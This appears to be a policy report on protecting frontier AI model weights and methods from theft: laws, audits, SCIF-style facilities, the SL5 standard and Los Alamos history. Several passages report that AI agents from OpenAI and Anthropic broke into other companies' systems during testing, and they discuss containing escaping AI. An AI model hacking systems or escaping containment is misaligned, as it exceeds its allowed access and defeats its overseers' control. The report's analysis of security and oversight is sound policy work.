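The White House has relied on agreements with the companies. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. Conner notes that the order explicitly states it does not create a licensing requirement. The administration finalised the framework in August but kept it from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner also asks who has been allowed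 to read it and whether it stops companies from sharing their models with other governments.

The framework is for testing models, so the government would learn little from it about how well a company guards its weights. Thirty days would also be too short for a substantial security audit, since Brundage and colleagues think even moderate assurance takes months.

A company that refuses to take part faces no formal penalty, but it might hesitate to refuse because the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

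President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026, and Trump posted it on social media. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the companies agreed to have "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. They also promised to try to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

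These promises came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. They concern AI escaping, while a security audit is mainly about keeping out spies. A limit on outgoing data can slow down both an escaping agent and a thief, so an auditor hired under the accord might examine some controls that also matter for a security audit. But the company writes the auditor's contract, and without breaking any promise quoted from the accord, it could leave out staff vetting, office security and the list of people who can copy the weights.

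It is also unclear who would act on a bad result. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" set the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. This is presumably the Task Force for Super Intelligence, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which two senators urged Clayton to deal with AI safety and cybersecurity threats together. Clayton's position could be useful, since an intelligence chief would know more than most officials about which foreign intelligence services are targeting the companies, but it would not give an auditor any legal power.

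### State laws that hold companies to their own plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to deal with the security of frontier models. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company doesn't follow its own framework.

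In effect, each company writes its own standard. If a company promises that two people will approve every copy of its weights, an investigator can show that it broke its word. That would be much harder if the company had promised only "industry-leading protections". The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. The $1 million penalty is also small, equal to about 18 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year, and such a company may worry more about bad publicity.

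SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for espionage, the company might never have to tell California. The state also has no inspectors who could look for such a theft.

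Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One choice is how to use two newer laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence. Since SB 53 makes a company's security promises binding, a registered auditor might be able to test whether the company keeps them, but only if the company or the state requests a test and the auditor gets access to the right systems.

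Newsom's office published a report on 18 November that recommends going much further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. It could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Checks during training would matter for security because the company then holds weights that nobody outside has seen. The announcement is mostly about dangerous models, though, so legislators would have to add protection against spies to the baseline. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

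New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. It gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further with an act that provides for third-party audits. How much those audits improve security will depend on whether auditors test a company's defences or only compare its documents with the law.

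### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest powers now in force. Article 55 requires companies to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model through the company's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw the model from that market.

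Fines for these companies can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million, or 11 days of revenue, which is probably more than it would cost to improve security.

However, the articles on general-purpose models do not mention entering a company's premises. The Commission could ask OpenAI for a list of everyone with access to its weights, but it would have trouble checking whether a stranger can follow an employee into the server room in Texas. The law also exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market. Companies are likely to argue that this exempts their unreleased models from the Commission's oversight, although a spy can get access to those models only by stealing them.

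A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts for the Commission in 2025, mostly explains what counts as "adequate". Its safety and security chapter asks each company to set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. That is roughly SL3, unless the company concludes it should also expect foreign intelligence services. The wording of the goal matters a great deal because a company's protections may cover some insiders but not others. Anthropic, for example, says its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

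The code recommends more specific measures: a register of every place where weights are stored, background checks, outside security reviews and tests in which people try to break in. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same aims. The code also asks them to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. California requires a report of such a breach only if someone has been hurt. The code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief could simply download the better model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 and find another way to show that it does.

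The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. The cause is again the break-ins by AI agents under test, so the investigations would start from a failure of containment, but they could still set a precedent for security. If the companies successfully claim that the research exemption covers these tests, the Commission will struggle to demand evidence about how they protect models still in development. If the claim fails, the Commission could use the same powers to ask how the companies guard against spies.

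The United Kingdom has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models with the companies' agreement, and a company can decline. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists the missing statutory powers, including access to models, independent verification of safety claims, compulsory incident reports, a power to stop dangerous systems, and controls on training and on the use of models inside a company. Controls on training and internal use might let an inspector examine a model long before release. Business Quarter reported in December, however, that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

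### Bills and drafts in Congress

Three bills now in Congress would set up an evaluation system for advanced AI under a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations do the testing. MONITOR would require approval before a model's release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

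All three mainly concern what models do, and an evaluator testing whether a model can help make a weapon has no particular reason to check who can copy it. SAFE would still be the most useful for security, because it would place government staff on site, and a future law could have them check security too. The Commerce Secretary could also include protection against theft in the safety standards that models must meet. But most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. By then, if algorithms kept improving at their past rate, a model as capable as today's best would need less than a quarter of the computing power, and far more companies could have one worth stealing.

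In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate draft. It would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The senators had not published a text or settled who would run the safety tests.

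The senators' draft would also override state AI laws, while the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave stronger state laws in place. If Congress overrode California's SB 53 without replacing its rule on unreleased weights, companies that do not work for the Pentagon could have weaker legal duties to protect their models than they do now.

Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the NSA review models. But reviewing only the models would make little use of the agency's knowledge of how governments break into networks.

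*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned proposal from November, comes closest to a government security audit. Its resident examiners would check protection against theft using a published scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. For example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would need stronger protection than one that could not. The scale would be based on how the government classifies nuclear sites and biological laboratories, and NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish it.

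Six months is optimistic, given how much RAND's experts disagreed about stopping state attackers. The scale covers only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a model that poses little danger but contains valuable research methods could get a low rating. The proposal is also vague about what happens to a company that fails an inspection. It would allow civil penalties for companies that knowingly hide serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs, but these appear in its section on AI for military and intelligence use. It does not specify whether an examiner could make a company stop work until it had repaired a fault. A bill based on the proposal would need to add that power, or examiners might find faults that nobody repairs, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

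### Where the gaps are

None of the measures in force combines a right to enter a company with a government standard for protecting its weights.

| Measure and status in December 2026 | Who may enter or demand evidence | Security or model? | Standard | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513: in force, depends on new Pentagon rules | No right of entry | Security | Left to the Pentagon; top tier similar to national security systems | No set penalty; possible loss of contract |
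| Executive Order 14409: voluntary framework, unpublished | Government gets early access to models by agreement | Model | Unpublished | No formal penalty |
| September accord: signed, voluntary | Auditors the company hires | Mainly model | Companies' own controls | No legal penalty |
| SB 53: in force | State receives reports but has no inspectors | Both; covers unreleased weights | Company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
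| RAISE Act: starts January 2027 | State office receives reports | Mainly model | Company's own framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act: enforceable since August 2026 | Commission can demand documents and access to models | Both | "Adequate" protection; code lets companies set the goal | Fines up to 3 per cent of turnover; market limits |
| United Kingdom: no AI statute | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Mainly model | None in law | None in law |
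| Banks–Gillibrand bill: proposed | Pentagon can demand regular reports | Both | Voluntary guidance | Left to Pentagon rules and contracts |
| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Mainly model | Government safety standards | Blocked release, emergency halt |
| MONITOR Act: introduced | Independent organisations | Mainly model | Federal approval before release | No release |
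| FRONTIER Act: revised bill | Independent organisations | Mainly model | No binding federal standard | Government can block dangerous models |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft: no text as of mid-September | Undecided | Mainly model | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Blocked release, with appeal to a court |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*: proposal | Federal examiners with full access | Both | Hazard levels with matching safeguards | Unclear for poor security |

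## What a secured research facility is

Most laws and bills so far would regulate AI companies in the buildings they already use. The other proposal is to move the most sensitive work into a secured facility, where one authority approves the building, networks, staff access and procedures together. The authority has to consider them together because a vault door does little to protect a server on the company's ordinary network, and disconnecting the server doesn't make it safe if a cleaner can reach it alone at night.

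### Six kinds of site

People use the word "secure" for very different places.

| Site | What it adds | Who approves it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked office floor | Badge readers, closed meeting rooms | The company | The network, laptops and staff it shares with the rest of the company |
| Hardened commercial data centre | Guards, dedicated rooms, limits on outgoing data | The company and its cloud provider | Internet connections, the provider's staff |
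| SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) | A sealed, soundproof, alarmed room or building without personal devices | A US intelligence agency | What people remember; computers need a separate approval |
| Air-gapped classified computing site | Computers with no link to outside networks, users with clearances | The agency responsible for the information | Disks that people carry in and out, insiders |
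| National laboratory | A permanent workforce with clearances, guards, its own classified computers | The US energy department, for the nuclear weapons laboratories | Staff who travel, publish and live in town |
| Isolated campus | Staff live on site, with limits on travel and outside contact | No established scheme for AI | Spies recruited before they arrive |

Locked office floors and commercial data centres usually do not meet the definition, because no single authority approves their buildings, networks and staff together. The closed-off areas at OpenAI and Meta are locked office floors. The best-known isolated campus is wartime Los Alamos, where scientists lived behind a fence while they built the first atomic bombs.

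The other kinds of site overlap. A national laboratory contains SCIFs, and a SCIF may contain an air-gapped computer, which is one with no connection to outside networks. The term "SCIF" describes only the building, so a company that promises to put its model in a SCIF has not yet explained who could copy the model over a network connection.

Commercial firms are starting to build at these higher grades. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres. The plan suggests that commercial AI computing can meet the SCIF standard. But the customers are US intelligence and defence agencies, and the cloud is meant to protect their secrets rather than an AI company's next model.

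### How a SCIF gets its accreditation

SCIFs must meet the requirements of ICD 705, a US intelligence directive. A government agency that needs classified work done at a site must first sponsor it. An accrediting official then approves the plans, has the finished space inspected, and can later withdraw the approval. A company cannot get accreditation just because its secrets are valuable. Model weights are not normally classified, so an AI company would have to either persuade an agency to sponsor its site or build to the standard without official approval.

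Thiergart and colleagues base the physical part of their SL5 draft on ICD 705, whose main requirements they summarise:

- The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with no gaps around ducts and cables. Windows are allowed only where safety codes demand them, and must not open.
- The barrier muffles sound. At the lower of the two permitted grades, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it.
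- Shielding blocks radio signals from the equipment, and a separate power supply stops outsiders from inferring what the machines are doing from the electricity they draw.
- Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if the secret material is in locked containers, and five if it is in the open.

The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and requires a pair of interlocking doors at each entrance so that nobody can follow a colleague in. A rack of running AI chips presumably counts as material in the open, so guards would need to be very close by.

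A company may not need all of this. Thiergart and colleagues would choose the requirements based on whether the company is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage and theft of methods. For example, soundproofing does little to protect weights, because people can't pass them on by talking, but it does a lot to protect conversations about a new training method.

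They also think SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centres. This seems likely, because each opening in a facility is a potential way in. An ordinary SCIF might be an office with a few ducts, but a large AI data centre needs openings for cables that carry as much power as a town uses and for pipes that carry the heat away.

The draft's weakest point is that it lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that the building meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions. Self-certification worked badly for the Pentagon's suppliers, and a security chief who has just spent billions on a building will find it hard to fail it. Without approval from an outside authority, the site would be built like a SCIF but lack the assurance that accreditation provides.

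### Clearances and compartments

Security inside a SCIF depends on who may enter and what each person may learn. The US government grants security clearances at three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. Even someone with a top secret clearance needs further approval, and a job that requires access, to see the intelligence that SCIFs protect. This intelligence is divided into compartments, and the government approves access to each one separately.

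AI companies cannot grant government clearances, so the SL5 draft replaces them with five "sensitivity levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5. Staff at SenL-3 have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Some restrictions on SenL-5 staff continue after they leave the company. But when vetting candidates, the company can use only records lawfully open to private employers, so it may never learn that an intelligence agency has seen a candidate meeting a foreign spy.

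The draft's rules on entry also look hard to apply. Every terminal on the protected network must be in a "Red Zone", the draft's term for space built to the SCIF standard. Only SenL-5 staff may be there without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Yet the draft reserves SenL-5 for people who look after the weights. Taken literally, these rules mean that a researcher who only runs small experiments would need either the strictest vetting in the company or an escort all day. A site that operates round the clock would also need at least nine SenL-5 staff to keep two present (2 × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours a week = 8.4). A later version will probably have to relax one of these rules.

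Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented case to show how compartments would change daily work. Dr Chen, who chooses training data, wants to know how well a secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves a copy on a laptop. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system logs the transfer.

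At ISL5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. The request goes through administrators who are not cleared to see technical content. Two researchers in the other compartment write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and the disk changes hands at a fixed meeting point under a two-person rule.

A foreign service that recruited Chen would get the summary but not the recipe. If the company kept its methods in ten such compartments, the service would need at least ten recruits to collect them all. The drawback is that questions that used to take five minutes to answer might take days, and AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

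### What could move

A company could move its stored weights, training runs, experiments, researchers or only its outside reviewers into a secured facility. The costs of these options differ enormously.

Stored weights are the easiest to move. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a paperback, which can be kept in a safe. The model can't be used while it is stored there, so storage suits only a model that the company has decided not to run, and only if the company deletes every other copy. Running the model inside the site requires AI chips, power and cooling, though usually far less than training it.

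Training is the hardest computing job to move because the SL5 draft would require large transfers between buildings to go by disk. This rule applies to "Weight Enclaves", the innermost areas where machines can read the weights. Machines training a model across several sites normally exchange updates over a fast network. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, training that exchanges updates by disk once a day. At that rate, a run that needed 100,000 exchanges would take 274 years, so the company would need either a training method with far fewer exchanges or one very large building.

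Experiments on new methods need fewer chips at a time but many more people. Moving the experiments without the researchers would protect the code and results, but the researchers would still discuss them in ordinary offices. To protect the methods, the company has to move the researchers' desks and meetings too. The researchers can still work in a city. The SL5 draft allows an office in San Francisco on the protected network if it meets the same physical standard as the data centre.

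Moving only outside reviewers is the smallest of these changes. Volkov and colleagues proposed secure reading rooms after two leaks. Meta's LLaMA model appeared on the internet forum 4chan a week after its announcement, although Meta had meant to release it gradually to researchers and partners. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of another company that had received a copy.

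A company can avoid leaks by limiting reviewers to sending the model questions, but then they cannot examine how it works inside. In a reading room, they could have full access to the model. They would hand over their phones at the door, armed guards would protect the building, and staff would regularly search for devices left behind.

Such a room would protect weights well. If a reviewer smuggled in a camera and photographed 5,000 new weights on a screen every second, copying one trillion weights would take more than six years. The room would protect methods much less, because a reviewer can remember them.

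Volkov and colleagues also suggest a cheaper version, a laptop with no USB port or printer connection that can only log in to the company's research system. The company could lock the laptop remotely if the reviewer behaved oddly.

Reading rooms would not have solved the Mistral problem, because the model had gone to business partners who wanted to build products with it. Volkov and colleagues believe that the rooms could be good value in universities and cities with many AI researchers, but they leave open whether working in one would cut a reviewer's productivity by 20 per cent or by a factor of ten. At a factor of ten, a three-week review would take more than half a year, and the company might have released the model by then.

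*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence institute RUSI, drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier AI companies.

### The SL5 programme

Two plans go much further than reading rooms. Nevo proposes a US government programme that the White House would coordinate over two to three years. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft standard, works mainly with the companies. Both plans call for preparing the buildings, chips and vetting in advance, so that a company could move to SL5 when a model became important enough. The Task Force wants the move to take no more than six months from the decision.

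The facility's design has two layers. The outer layer is a network for research, training and internal use of models, with no connection to outside networks. It can link several sites, and each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. The inner layer consists of the Weight Enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run and nobody may write code interactively.

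This network is air-gapped only in a somewhat loose sense, because the cables between sites may run for hundreds of miles outside the fence. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether encryption can protect such long links against a leading state.

Nevo's programme covers five areas, each of which still lacks something important:

| Area | What the US government would do | What is still missing |
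|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Help chip makers use the government's anti-tamper technology; fund research and test laboratories; perhaps stockpile critical parts | AI chips that shut out the rest of the computer and resist physical attack |
| Software | Have the NSA develop ways to audit AI companies' code; have the research agency DARPA develop ways to rewrite unsafe code and prove programs correct | Proof methods that ordinary engineers can apply to very large codebases |
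| Personnel | Develop staff screening; set up a way to report threats; perhaps protect key people | A private equivalent of a government clearance |
| Facilities | Study feasibility, build small pilots, then a full-scale site | A site that can make full use of frontier AI and also defend it against a state's top-priority operations |
| Shared support | Run attack exercises; collect intelligence on threats to AI; speed up clearances for key industry staff | Intelligence teams dedicated to these threats |

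The pilot facilities would run models but not train them from scratch. They would let engineers test the technology and could serve government customers. They could also house a model in an emergency, if its makers discovered only after training that it needed much better protection.

A public-private partnership would operate the full-scale site for the government, much as contractors operate national laboratories. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars does not show how much the security would add to the cost, because a large AI data centre with ordinary security can also cost that much. The Task Force's draft does not include cost estimates for its measures.

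The missing chips are probably the hardest problem. Signing every program that runs near the weights is not enough, because an attacker who controls the host computer might run approved programs in an unapproved order. For instance, one program might copy part of the weights into temporary storage, and another might then send out whatever is stored there as an ordinary result.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, current products cannot prevent such combinations. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the chip itself checks the order of the steps. A company could also merge the steps into larger programs and check each program as a whole. This would not require the chip maker's help but might complicate the software.

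Some of the other parts exist but are reserved for government work. The NSA certifies a stronger class of encryption device for government agencies and their contractors, and a government programme for trusted chip factories is open only to companies with government contracts. A private company might therefore need the government's cooperation even if it paid for the entire site.

The Task Force has grown quickly, but its target date has slipped a little. In May 2025, Thiergart described a group of around 40 people who hoped to make SL5 possible within three years, ideally sooner. By March 2026, the technical group had 100 people and the target was 2028 or 2029. The current version of the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, updated on 4 June 2026, contains 43 controls. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the think tank that helps run the group, also promises a roadmap for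 reaching SL5.

The group has since started prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies, according to a staff profile from MATS, a research training programme. Testing rules at a mock site can reveal which ones are unworkable before construction starts, but it cannot establish that the finished building would stop an attack by a state.

The draft's main use case is a company that is close to automating its own AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If that forecast and the one for the first SL5 site are both right, the site could open after the work it should protect has begun.

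### One copy at Los Alamos

An OpenAI model already runs at a site that meets the definition. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at all three US nuclear weapons laboratories would share the model.

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of the o3 model, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), a Vox report quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer had moved to a classified network and was running o3 there, for work that would include studies of how plutonium ages.

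The site protects this copy of o3, but OpenAI was already selling access to the model, so other copies were running in commercial data centres. A thief would target the copy that was easiest to steal. If, for illustration, a spy has a 1 per cent chance of stealing the Los Alamos copy and a 20 per cent chance of stealing one elsewhere, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.99 × 0.80), or 20.8 per cent. Perfect security at Los Alamos would only reduce that to 20 per cent.

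The classified network mainly protects the laboratories' own secrets, such as the questions weapons scientists ask the model and the data they give it. This is a good reason to have the network, but it does not make o3 a secured model, because a company has to account for every copy of a model to secure it.

Venado is also far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, each capable of about 10^15 calculations a second. If training used 40 per cent of that capacity, a run of 10^26 calculations would take about three years.

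Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) wants support for a national effort to build frontier-class models with its data, including records of weapons tests. A model trained at Los Alamos could stay on site permanently, so the site's security would protect every copy. To train such a model, Los Alamos would need a much larger computer or a much more efficient training method.

### Training inside and selling outside

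A company might train a model in a sealed site and then sell access to millions of customers. It could keep the weights inside and send out only the model's answers, but a strict limit on outgoing data would leave far too little capacity for a popular product. If it copies the weights to commercial data centres, the model is only as secure as the least secure of those centres.

Sealed training would still protect the model in the months before release, when a theft would gain a rival the most time. It would also keep the training code and failed experiments inside the facility and make sabotage during training harder. The company could record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights before they left, and each data centre could check its copy against that fingerprint.

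The company could also keep its strongest model inside and sell a smaller one. Thiergart and colleagues expect frontier models to become more valuable for internal research than for sales to customers. A company whose best model is worth more for research might lose relatively little by not selling it, while one that depends on those sales would lose much more. The second company could claim SL5 protection for its best model only until the model's release.

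### Cloud tools and AI assistants

Researchers normally look things up online, download free software and ask AI assistants to write code. None of this works across an air gap, and ISL4 already rules out outside coding assistants.

A frontier company has an advantage because it makes its own AI assistants and can install one inside the facility. The SL5 draft assumes a similar arrangement, in which a powerful model in the Weight Enclave could write the plan for an experiment and a weaker model outside the enclave, but still on the protected network, could carry it out. The assistant would have no live web search, though, and new software packages would have to pass screening before anyone could use them. An outside reviewer who relies on a different company's assistant might have to work without it.

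Procedures matter as much as physical barriers in a secured facility. If screening a small software package takes three weeks, a researcher may type the problem into a chatbot at home, disclosing a sensitive method without using the facility's network. An inspector would therefore need to know how quickly staff can get the tools they request.

*Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to heads of security, recommends that a company prepare before it cuts employees off from the internet. With employees' consent, the company would monitor which websites they use and find a replacement for each. For example, it could download Wikipedia and give some employees a separate computer for social media to see whether they like it. This would cost little compared with a new building and would show which jobs researchers cannot yet do offline.

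## Whether sensitive research should move to secured facilities

Some advocates want companies to move far more into secured facilities than stored weights or a few outside reviewers. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* calls for models to be trained and run in air-gapped data centres guarded like military bases, and for all research staff to work in SCIFs. Harris and Harris, the two founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which describes how the United States could set up a national project to build AI that outperforms people at every task. They concluded that such a project would have to move its research to sites it can protect from spies, preferably new ones far from cities. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) draws on their findings to warn that China could reach advanced AI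 first, perhaps through espionage or sabotage.

The case for moving all sensitive research to secured facilities depends on five claims. The first two are that foreign states can steal the most important secrets from ordinary offices, and that isolation blocks routes that better locks and software do not. The next two are that the research can continue after the move, and that the lead the move protects will last long enough to justify it. The last is that the added secrecy and government involvement would do less harm than theft. If any of these claims is false, moving everything makes little sense, though a smaller move might still be worthwhile.

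### What spies can take from an office

There is good evidence that a capable state could steal secrets from AI companies' offices. In July 2026, three researchers from a small firm reached OpenAI's private code within days, and an intelligence service has far more people and time. Insiders can steal secrets using very simple methods. According to the indictment of the Google engineer Linwei Ding, which Aschenbrenner cites, Ding pasted material from Google's source files into Apple's Notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network without being caught immediately.

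Some secrets can leak without anyone taking a file. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight might let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

The evidence that states have already stolen a lot from these offices is weaker than the evidence that they could. Harris and Harris consider it almost certain that China has penetrated all the leading US companies, and relay insiders' claims that states regularly stole the weights of leading models. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes two attacks that Harris and Harris learned about from officials and data centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a big technology company's AI data centre. In the other, attackers targeted a component whose failure would have shut down a similar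 site for months. Outsiders cannot check these accounts, because the sources are anonymous and the accounts do not identify the companies or what the thieves took.

Officials worry about the theft of research results as well as model weights. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused the work. Like a training method, such a result might fit on a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop someone from stealing it.

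### Spies inside Los Alamos

Los Alamos is the best-known test of whether isolation can protect research from a state. The US Army built the town in the New Mexico mountains in 1943, fenced it and censored the mail. The Soviet Union still had at least four spies there, three of whom are well documented:

| Spy | Job | What the Soviet Union learned | What happened to the spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist on the British team | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb, with dimensions; later, how fast the US was producing bomb material | Confessed in 1950, served nine years in prison |
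| Theodore Hall | Physicist, aged 18 on arrival | A separate account of "implosion", in which explosives squeeze the plutonium core | Never charged; publicly identified in the 1990s |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Rough sketches of moulds for the shaped explosives | Confessed in 1950, served just under ten years |

Historians identified the fourth, an engineer called Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

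The atomic spies all had legitimate access, so fences and guards made little difference. Vetting also failed to stop Fuchs, who had been a Communist in Germany. The Americans had relied on British checks of him. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the US plutonium bomb. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviets one or two years.

Isolation gave Los Alamos some protection against spies. As far as is known, Germany and Japan never got one in. Isolation also made it harder for a spy inside to meet his contacts. When Fuchs moved there from New York in August 1944, his Soviet courier lost touch with him for about six months, and they met only a few times in the following year. But a few meetings were enough to pass on the design of the bomb, and they would also be enough to pass on a training method.

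The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss problems from across the project at regular meetings. This probably helped them finish the bomb in little more than two years, but it also let Fuchs and Hall learn about work outside their own jobs. Stricter compartments would have limited what each spy could learn but slowed the research.

Aschenbrenner gives a more encouraging example of secrecy from the years before Los Alamos. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. Early the next year, the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that it could not. The German project chose heavy water instead, a decision Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. Some historians doubt this, because another German physicist had suspected that impurities in the graphite caused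 Bothe's result. Fermi kept his measurements secret without moving his work to a secured facility.

After stealing the design of the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which took years. By contrast, a state that steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as it has enough suitable chips, and many states already have some.

### What isolation adds to a better office

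A company can close many routes for leaks and theft without moving its researchers to a secured facility. Aschenbrenner mentions trading firms such as Jane Street, where an employee could give away much of the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. These firms work in ordinary offices and protect their secrets with strict internal rules. But their main adversaries are competitors, few of which can threaten an employee's family or intercept a shipment of computers.

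| Route | What a better office can do | What an isolated site adds | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking over the internet | Fast updates, fewer accounts | No connection to outside networks | Infected disks and equipment |
| Eavesdropping | Device searches, phone bans in key rooms | Distance, shielding | Conversations away from the site |
| A recruited employee | Vetting, two-person rules | Fewer outside contacts, searches at the gate | Whatever the employee remembers |
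| Tampered hardware | Tests on samples | No direct way to send data out | Sabotage |
| Questions from customers | Account checks, query limits | Nothing, once the model is on sale | Distillation |

Isolation helps most against remote hacking, but it can fail even there. The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged equipment at Iran's air-gapped uranium plant at Natanz, probably after getting in on USB drives. The attackers did not need to extract data, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped them.

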